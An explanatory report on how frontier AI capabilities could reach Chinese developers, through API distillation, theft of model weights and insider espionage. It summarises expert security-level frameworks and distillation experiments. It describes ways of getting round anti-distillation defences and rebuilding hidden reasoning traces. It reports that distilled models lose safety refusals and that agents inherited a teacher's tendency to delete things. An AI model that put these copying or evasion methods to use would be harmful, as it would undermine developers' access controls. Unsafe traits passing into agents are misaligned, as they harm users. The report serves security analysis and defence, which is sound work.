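# How frontier AI models could reach China: copying through the API, insider espionage, and the value of controlling access

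## What can be taken from an AI lab, and by whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, American companies build the strongest ones, chiefly Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Most of these models are closed, which means customers can send requests and read the answers, but the model itself stays on machines that the developer or its cloud partners run. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax compete with far less computing power, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

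Those developers do a good deal of their own research, but they can also gain from the American models in two main ways. A developer can send a closed model a very large number of requests and train its own model on the answers. Or someone can steal the model or the know-how behind it, often with an insider's help. Requests pass through the provider's servers, so companies can count the exchanges they detect, which number in the millions. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never learn that a second copy exists.

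### Weights, algorithmic insights and outputs

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model gives good answers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker.

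That makes the weights the obvious target. In a study of how to protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) argued that they combine the results of everything a lab has paid for in chips, data and better methods. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the file itself may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. This need not take much hardware. The chip maker AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3, a Chinese model with a file of about 1.56 terabytes, on eight data-centre chips. Serving millions of customers would take far more, but an intelligence service that wanted a model only for its own hackers would not need that capacity.

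The holder of stolen weights can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. But the weights don't include the developer's later improvements, so their advantage shrinks each time a newer model comes out.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make training work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include new model designs, methods for refining a model after its main training, and ways to run it faster. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Because such knowledge partly substitutes for chips, a developer short of chips has reason to steal it.

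A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, though a thief without these might sell it to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had learned the technique of refining a model with human ratings of its answers before that technique was published. The adversary would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. They estimate that an insight stays useful for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it independently.

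Labs can quickly rediscover a rival's methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. It adds that even a lab that knew a rival's methods on release day would need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would move on.

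The remaining asset is the model's outputs, which labs sell. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher), so that the student learns some of the teacher's skill. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Distillation that breaks the provider's terms or regional limits is called unauthorized distillation, and US agencies also call it adversarial distillation.

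Distillation gives the taker a better model of its own, with some of the teacher's behaviour. The taker still has to supply a reasonably good student model, the chips to train it, and staff who know which questions are worth asking. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation could cut a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold without eliminating it. Students much smaller than the teacher learn less, and broad reasoning ability probably still requires developers to do their own large-scale training by trial and error.

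A student model keeps what it has learned, but its developer must distil again to catch up each time the teacher model improves. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, observes, however, that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model. American hardware also generates the answers used for training, which leaves the Chinese developer's scarce chips free for other work.

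The three assets partly overlap. Weights reveal some of the methods that produced them, and a thief who runs a stolen model can also distil from it as much as they like, because no provider is tracking the requests.

### What an API gives and what it withholds

An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules by which one program can use another. Suppose a bank wants Claude to summarise its customers' letters. The bank's software sends the text of a letter over the internet to a data centre, which runs the model and returns a summary. However many letters the bank sends, it receives only text, and the model's weights never leave the data centre.

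OpenAI gave this separation as a reason for serving outsiders through an API. In October 2023, it explained that it did so to ensure "the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

Besides keeping a model's weights secret, a provider that controls access decides who may open an account, how much each customer may request, and whether to show a reasoning trace, the intermediate working a model produces before its final answer. It can also monitor traffic, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently gives up these powers when it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. If a closed model's weights are stolen,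 the developer likewise loses these powers over the thief's copy. Banning a distiller stops further requests but doesn't affect the answers already collected. Those answers are only a sample of what the model can do, whereas stolen weights give the thief the whole model.

Selling access also makes the weights harder to guard. RAND notes that customers expect a model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a lab can isolate the machines that hold it. Several companies may also hold copies of a model, so people who work outside the company that made it may be in a position to steal it. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI named Microsoft as a partner to which it distributed weights. According to CNAS, customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud send their requests to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of them.

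### Kinds of insider

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, who has legitimate access to a lab's systems or premises and either misuses that access or is used by others. Insiders have very different motives, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

A self-interested employee, who wants money or a better job, may copy documents before joining a competitor or founding a company, without any foreign government asking. A recruited employee was honest when hired but later agreed to help an outside party, for pay or out of conviction. A coerced employee gave in to threats, perhaps against relatives abroad. Background checks at hiring will miss both because there is nothing to find yet. A planted hire applied for the job in order to steal, so careful vetting has at least a chance of catching them.

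The lab depends on other firms to vet the contractors they supply, even though a data-centre technician or cloud engineer may have closer access to the machines than most of the lab's researchers. A careless employee who means no harm can also let an outsider in through a password or an unlocked laptop. The intruder's activity then looks like a staff member's in the lab's monitoring software.

Which insiders matter depends on what the thief wants. Model weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and a security team could notice an unusual transfer of that size. RAND, which grades protection of every kind on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5, adds that most people who work with a model don't need to read the full file, so a lab can limit that permission to a few. Insights are far harder to protect because many researchers and engineers need them daily, and some of the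 most valuable could be passed on in a phone call. In a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held with 20 experts, participants rated human spying and weaknesses in personnel and procedure as highly feasible routes for every grade of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are a small group's opinions about what attackers could do, and don't show how often such attacks have happened. They do suggest that defences against hackers alone leave much of the know-how exposed.

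Theft is also hard to distinguish from normal professional life. Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers and job changes as ways ideas spread. People who change jobs cannot leave their experience behind, and they are entitled to use most of what they take with them.

### Lead time, and the meaning of "Chinese access"

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matching a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), Hugging Face, the site where developers publish such models, found that leading open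 models lagged by two to five months on some tests and that Chinese models held most of the top places for popularity.

Other estimates of the American lead time, the number of months its best models are ahead, are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. The online journal Just Security gives an average lead of about seven months since 2023 and attributes it partly to America's advantage in computing power.

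The answer also varies by skill. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). A week later, British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The length of America's lead sets a rough limit on how much China gains by stealing model weights. If Chinese developers will match a public model in three months anyway, stealing it gets them there about three months sooner. They could gain more time in hacking skills, where the gap is wider, and more still from a model that its maker has not yet released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes such internal models as especially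 attractive targets. Copying may already have shortened the measured gap, in which case America's lead would be longer without it.

Some American models are not officially available in China. Anthropic does not sell Claude there or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so would-be users turn to proxy resellers, which sell access through accounts that hide the real user. "Chinese access" to American AI can mean several things. A programmer in Shanghai who pays a reseller to have Claude fix a bug gets around a regional ban but does not improve any Chinese model. A lab that sends hundreds of thousands of similar requests and trains on the replies copies a skill from another company's model into its own. If an engineer steals the weights, the American developer loses control of the model entirely, even if its servers logged no requests.

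API exchanges and thefts of model weights can't be meaningfully added together. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese labs, but no number of exchanges amounts to a file of weights, and stealing that file would count as one incident. Even distillation and ordinary API use are hard to separate, because resellers mix the two kinds of requests. It also matters who takes the model, since a start-up looking for customers would use it differently from an intelligence service looking for weapons.

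The defences differ just as much. Blocking suspicious API customers will turn away some honest ones, while locking down the weights and dividing researchers into isolated teams will slow the lab's own work. Which route gives Chinese developers more, and how much is it worth giving up to close each one?

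## What security analysts infer about each route

A lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights, so security analysts judge the risk of theft by what attackers could do. They list the ways someone could reach the weights, ask experienced people which attackers could carry out each one, and work out which defences would stop them. This can show that a route is open or a defence is missing, but not how often anyone tries the route or succeeds.

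Most of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier labs, 12 security specialists from government and industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also searched published sources for real attacks. It listed an attack if it found a case where the attack had succeeded, if most experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

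That process produced 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to protected data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means working through people, for example by bribing them. RAND found that the vast majority of the 38 had been used in the real world, though mostly against targets other than AI labs.

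### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, based on what they can put into a single operation. Each class can do everything the weaker classes can. Each has a matching security level, which describes a system that would probably stop attackers in that class.

| Class of attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
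| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | SL4 |
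| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 |

The same government can appear in both the OC4 and OC5 rows. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that they mount OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. China's chance of stealing a particular model therefore depends partly on how much its government wants that model.

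SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. A lab updates its software, requires more than a password to log in, keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and brings in outsiders to test its security. SL3 adds a programme to detect insider threats and restricts staff to software that lets them use the weights but makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At SL5, all weights that aren't serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

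RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. It believed that standard products and practices could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for companies that offer their models online.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limiting data flow would stop thieves without disrupting legitimate work.

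### How feasible each attack looks

The experts scored each attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker. These are RAND's scores for distillation and for several attacks that work through people:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
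| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Suppliers with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each score is a rough estimate of how likely one operation is to succeed with the attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. So a 5 for bribery doesn't mean that a state could probably steal a frontier model from a well-defended lab by paying someone. But a state can try more than once. With ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time.

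The scores are also less certain than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND combined their numbers, ranges and remarks into rounded estimates of the central opinion instead of calculating averages. Opinions varied widely on human intelligence, and experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. The table is therefore least reliable for the case most relevant here, a foreign intelligence service recruiting someone at a lab.

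Distillation's low scores contrast with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs, but they are a poor guide to how common or useful distillation is. RAND was studying the theft or mimicry of weights, and it left the defence of legitimate APIs against misuse outside its scope. Most of the experts also said they were very unsure about attacks specific to AI. RAND did include some relevant defences at SL3, such as limiting requests from one set of credentials, though a customer with many accounts could get around that.

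According to RAND, counting known thefts instead of relying on such opinions would be misleading. The most advanced intruders usually stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A short list of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that labs are safe, but it does not show that undetected thefts have happened.

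### Which level would stop a state-backed insider

Experts who disagreed about much else came to agree that insiders were a significant source of risk. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover them, starting with a disgruntled employee acting alone. Such an employee has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but RAND puts them in the same class as a crime syndicate because a senior researcher may already have the access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get.

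A state can give an insider money, technical help and legal cover. The operation then belongs in OC4, or in OC5 if it is among the state's top priorities, so the lab would need SL4 or SL5 to stop it. For example, the experts gave planting an employee the lowest score for OC3 attackers but a 3 for OC4. RAND generally places a defence at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1, so defences against planted employees start at SL4.

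These include a more advanced insider programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company. At SL5, nobody enters the weight storage area unsupervised. Many of these measures can work even if the lab never identifies the spy. For example, if several people must approve any sensitive use of the weights, a recruited employee can do less alone.

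### How well labs are protected now

Labs publish little that outsiders could use to check their security level. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of SL5 within a few years.

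Other estimates fall in the same range. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online essay, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, limits how much data can leave its network, but without the hardware enforcement that SL4 requires. The commentary also sees a series of lapses at Anthropic in early 2026 as signs of weak basic security. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive co-leads the task force, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5.

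None of these estimates rests on a published audit, and a single number can't show where a lab is weak. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A lab with excellent network controls but lax hiring could have several SL4 measures and still be vulnerable to a planted employee. If the estimates are about right, the better labs can probably resist criminals and employees acting alone, but not the kind of operation a leading state can run more than 100 times a year.

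### Why know-how is harder to confine

All these levels concern the weights. In their 2026 follow-up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights. They listed 44 attack vectors, drawing on their May 2025 expert workshop, follow-up interviews and published cases. Most of the vectors come from the earlier study. The six new ones include surveillance, looking over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal information in conversation, and risks from former employees.

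A lab can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but a training method may exist in code, an internal document, a slide and several people's memories, and protecting one of these does not protect the others.

The most valuable ideas are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The attention mechanism is central to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it changed the whole field. Yet workshop participants thought an idea like this could leak through a chat at a party. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, even if it is worth less.

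An insider can take something valuable without touching the model weights. Encrypting the weights, slowing their transfer and requiring a colleague's approval do not stop a researcher from sharing, from memory, which of twenty experiments worked. There may also be no unusual download to investigate. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a single knowledgeable employee can be enough to steal an insight.

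The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and each builds on the corresponding weight level. A lab can still aim higher for one asset than for the other, for instance SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. It grows stricter with each level.

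ISL1 adds little to ordinary security beyond private copies of AI models for internal testing and tools that detect intrusions. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and departing staff go through a formal exit process. ISL3, the first level aimed at insiders, formalizes this restricted sharing through compartments with lists of authorized members. It also requires the lab to label and track sensitive documents, screen new employees, watch for unusual behaviour on its systems, and ban personal devices from AI research.

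At ISL4, cryptography separates the compartments, so an employee planted by a state should be able to reach only one, which limits the loss if the lab fails to detect the spy. Researchers also face limits on foreign travel, remote work and what they may publish, and must report certain relationships. At ISL5, which is much stricter, staff need a government security clearance or an equivalent check, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on protected insights takes place at approved sites, which may include living quarters.

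These rules would slow research as well as theft, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much. The workshop participants mostly agreed that the highest levels were protective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a given company. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for some physical measures, such as soundproof rooms, while most participants with an intelligence background thought them essential against states.

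### What experts would fix first

By July 2026, researchers from RAND and several other organisations had studied which improvements should come first. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts. Five gave interviews at the start, 14 rated the importance of possible projects at a workshop, and seven others estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers then published separate rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness.

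A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance, with a score of 46.89. Sharing government threat intelligence with the labs ranked second (46.75). Rules for what AI agents may do ranked third (46.00). Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect model weights and other data during processing, ranked fourth (42.73).

The order of the top projects depends heavily on how the researchers turned ratings into scores. Participants rated each project from one to five, but a five counted as 100 points and a four as only 10. With at most 14 people voting, one person changing a four to a five would raise a project's average by more than six points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place. Participants disagreed more about deterrence than about the average project, and much less about sharing intelligence. It is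 safer to conclude that the experts placed several kinds of government help near the top, with no clear first choice.

The researchers scored cost-effectiveness by dividing each project's average importance by its effort and by one plus the number of existing projects with the same aim. An online hub of security guidance came first with 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75. Deterrence scored 0.18. Under this formula, a low-effort project that nobody else is doing can rank above a far more important one, so this ranking is more useful for finding a manageable task than for finding where labs are most exposed.

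The proposal that most directly addresses insiders is government-backed background checks for lab staff with sensitive access. It scored 24.20 for importance, about half the score for deterrence, even though participants in RAND's workshop on insights had treated human spying as their top concern. The two results are compatible, because a threat can be serious even if a particular remedy does little to reduce it.

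Some of the people behind the rankings could profit from them. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits the security of AI labs, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular's researchers helped design the study and that several recommendations, including standards for testing and auditing, match services the company sells. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. Irregular doesn't sell deterrence, so its interest has less bearing on the deterrence result than on the standards for security testing, which came second for cost-effectiveness.

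The main studies also share authors. Sella Nevo of RAND is listed first on the 2024 report and co-wrote both 2026 papers, and Dan Lahav of Irregular worked on the 2024 report and the second 2026 paper. Their agreement that insiders and foreign states are serious threats is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

The experts focused mainly on theft, sabotage and the behaviour of AI agents. None of the published priorities mentions distillation by name, and the rankings offer little help in judging how much a rival could learn from a model's answers.

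## What experiments show about copying and theft

Experiments can directly measure how much a model gains from copying another through its API. Researchers train a student model on a teacher model's answers and compare the student's test scores before and after. No such experiment is needed for stolen weights, because an exact copy performs just like the original. For theft, the main question is how quickly a thief could get such a large file out of a guarded data centre.

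### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give "Canberra" 90 percent, "Sydney" 6 percent, and all other tokens a combined 4 percent.

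In classic distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student sees all of these numbers. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible at each step:

loss = −Σ T(w) log S(w)

T(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to token w, S(w) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) explains that the teacher's full set of probabilities carries more information than the right answer alone. For example, the student learns that "Sydney" is closer to the right answer than "banana" is.

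An API normally returns only text. Many providers once returned some token probabilities too, but have since restricted them because they help outsiders copy the model. The distiller then knows only which token the teacher picked. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, give the loss for this case, averaged over a text of N tokens:

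loss = −(1/N) Σ log S(next token | text so far)

S is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gave "Canberra" a 20 percent chance, that step adds 1.61 to the sum. If it gave 90 percent, the step adds only 0.11. Training lowers the sum, so the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text.

The teacher's picks are random draws from T, so averaging the text-only loss over enough answers to the same question gives the classic loss. But the distiller has to pay for many answers to learn what seeing the probabilities once would have shown.

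A distiller collects questions that require the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher, and discards poor answers, for example by running the code or checking a calculation. It then trains the student on the remaining answers. Libon and colleagues count questions and requests separately because good new questions are hard to produce, while repeating an old one costs only the fee for the request.

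A student that trains only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. The teacher can also help with this by grading the student's attempts or advising on them. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that could consult a closed model scored 59.8 on the main test when it was trained on its own scored attempts, and 55.4 when it was trained to imitate the responses it had received. The skill carried over to two outside tests of programming and computer use. A student with 4 billion weights gained about 5 points on each, with no adviser to consult.

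The same approach works for agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *ActionOPD* (2026) compared the decisions of teacher and student instead of their exact words, and raised students' average scores on four tests by 3.3 to 6.9 points. The stronger teacher produced the stronger students, even though it was a DeepSeek model and the students came from Alibaba's Qwen family. So a distiller can choose the most capable teacher even if it splits text into different tokens than the student does.

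### Why reasoning traces are especially valuable

If a teacher answers a word problem with just "18", the student has almost nothing to learn from. A reasoning trace shows how the teacher split the problem up and what it worked out at each step.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared training on answers alone with training on reasoning, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 0.76 percent before this training. Training on questions and answers alone raised the score to 3.43 percent, while training on reasoning from commercial models raised it to between 51.75 percent (with Google's Gemini as the teacher) and 54.78 percent (with GPT). A starting score below 1 percent suggests that the model mostly failed to reply in the form the test expected, so part of the gain may come from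 better formatting. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the advantage of reasoning was much smaller. The model scored 11.25 percent after training on answers alone and 12.09 to 16.33 percent after training on reasoning.

The main American providers now return a short summary instead of the full reasoning trace, but this protects less than one might expect. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) had a separate model write plausible reasoning to fit the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A student model with 8 billion weights trained on this reasoning scored 52.4 percent on MATH500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, compared with 16.4 percent for one trained directly on the summaries and answers.

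That gap probably overstates what the student gained, because training on terse answers can damage a model that already reasons well. In the same study, it cut another student's score from 71.2 to 61.0 percent. A fairer baseline is a student trained on the weak helper model's own reasoning. It scored 19.7 percent on a set of hard science and mathematics exam questions, while a student trained on reasoning fitted to GPT's answers scored 31.6 percent, so the extra 12 points must have come from GPT.

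*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) followed distillation with reinforcement learning, as a serious developer probably would. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. During this training, students that had learned from reasoning rebuilt from summaries improved about as much as students that had learned from full traces. This was true for summaries from Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

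Hidden reasoning traces can also leak. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw had let researchers move them between OpenAI models, which could make distillation cheaper.

### How much skill transfers

Early attempts to copy models by training on their answers had limited success. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models picked up its style far better than its ability. Human raters thought the models' replies rivalled ChatGPT's, but tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover.

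Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, got further by copying worked reasoning. In *O1 Replication Journey*, they trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, already specialised in mathematics, on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's o1 series. The trained model solved 13 of 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one more than o1-preview. But *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the solutions came from o1-mini, which solved 21.

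The group also tested whether mathematical reasoning would help with other tasks. It selected about 5,000 of the distilled answers, translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, and trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 examples in the two languages. Experts' ratings of the model's answers to planning questions rose from 81.6 to 88 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. The old pattern partly persisted, however, because the model's factual knowledge did not improve. Its accuracy fell slightly on two sets of factual questions and from 69.08 to 62.65 percent on a third. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the longer reasoning, in which the model generated fake searches and results.

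*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that distillation made small student models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. It trained the students on a teacher model's grading of their own attempts, in 27 combinations of method, model size and test. Every student's average accuracy on a single attempt rose, but it never exceeded the share of problems that the same student had solved at least once in many tries before distillation.

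Training on the teacher's own text can extend that limit. Javaheri and colleagues found that it increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then made some of these occasional successes reliable. Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The researchers tested the combination only on students with up to 3 billion weights because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. If the result holds for bigger models, the developers who gain most from American models' answers will be those that can afford heavy training of their own afterwards.

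Students do worse on unfamiliar work. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), the teacher succeeded on 20 of 44 tasks unlike those in the training data. A student with 8 billion weights, trained on just 37 of the teacher's traces, succeeded on 9 in one run and 11 in another. It also couldn't use all the reasoning available. On 18 hard tasks, students succeeded most often (44 percent) with the reasoning capped at 1,500 characters. They succeeded 17 percent of the time with twice that length and 6 percent with no reasoning.

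The benefit can also shrink as the student improves. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested matching a teacher's probabilities, which API customers usually can't do. On olympiad mathematics, this raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.30 points, made no difference for one with 4 billion, and lowered the score of one with 8 billion by about a point. The 4-billion student still got more than half the problems wrong, so it had room to improve. A Chinese lab whose best model trails the frontier by a few months might likewise gain less from each answer than a newcomer would, though nobody has published a test at that scale.

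### Whether safety behaviour transfers

American developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A distiller who collects only useful answers doesn't collect these refusals, and may also weaken its own model's refusals. Huang and colleagues saw a mild case of this, in which the student model's overall safety score fell from 94.3 to 93.0 percent, but its score on one of the three sets of questions fell from 92 to 86.5 percent.

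*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same problem across several model families. Distillation on harmless tasks made student models more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights and other AI models judged the answers. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that safety alignment also broke down in medical models, where a missing refusal could hurt a patient.

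Bad habits, however, can transfer unintentionally. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from training data unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teacher agents a tendency to delete things and then trained students on their output. Students with 8 billion weights chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time on average, against a baseline of 1.2 percent. Individual training runs ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent. It is less clear that hidden traits would pass from Claude to a Chinese model with a different origin.

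So a distilled model can have much of its teacher's skill in some area without the safeguards the teacher's developer built in, while a stolen model has those safeguards until the thief removes them.

### Making answers harder to learn from

Several groups have tried to alter a model's output so that people can still use it but a "student" model trained on it learns little. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, dates from 2025. It uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which tokens would teach the student badly, and the original model, or teacher, then favours those tokens as long as they remain plausible. Libon and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at roughly 40 percent for the student and 20 percent for the teacher.

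Those figures assume a student that trains on whatever it gets. Defended traces often break down into repetition (one in the study by Allouah and colleagues turns into the word "raiding" over and over), and a distiller can delete the junk. Libon and colleagues found that this alone raised the student's accuracy significantly, without a single extra request. Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the traces that helped it most. They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. On GSM8K the results were:

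| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student that trains on everything equally | Student that favours useful traces | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blended probabilities | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the more careful student, a provider would lower the copy's accuracy by only five points, while lowering its own model's accuracy by about five points and nearly tripling its generation time. Allouah and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on what leaks, since a real distiller could also ask new questions or rewrite the traces.

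*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the trace after the model has finished cuts students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent without harming the teacher's. But Allouah and colleagues found that in the published GSM8K data, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. Students learned little because hardly any reasoning remained, and customers would have had just as little to go on when checking the model's work.

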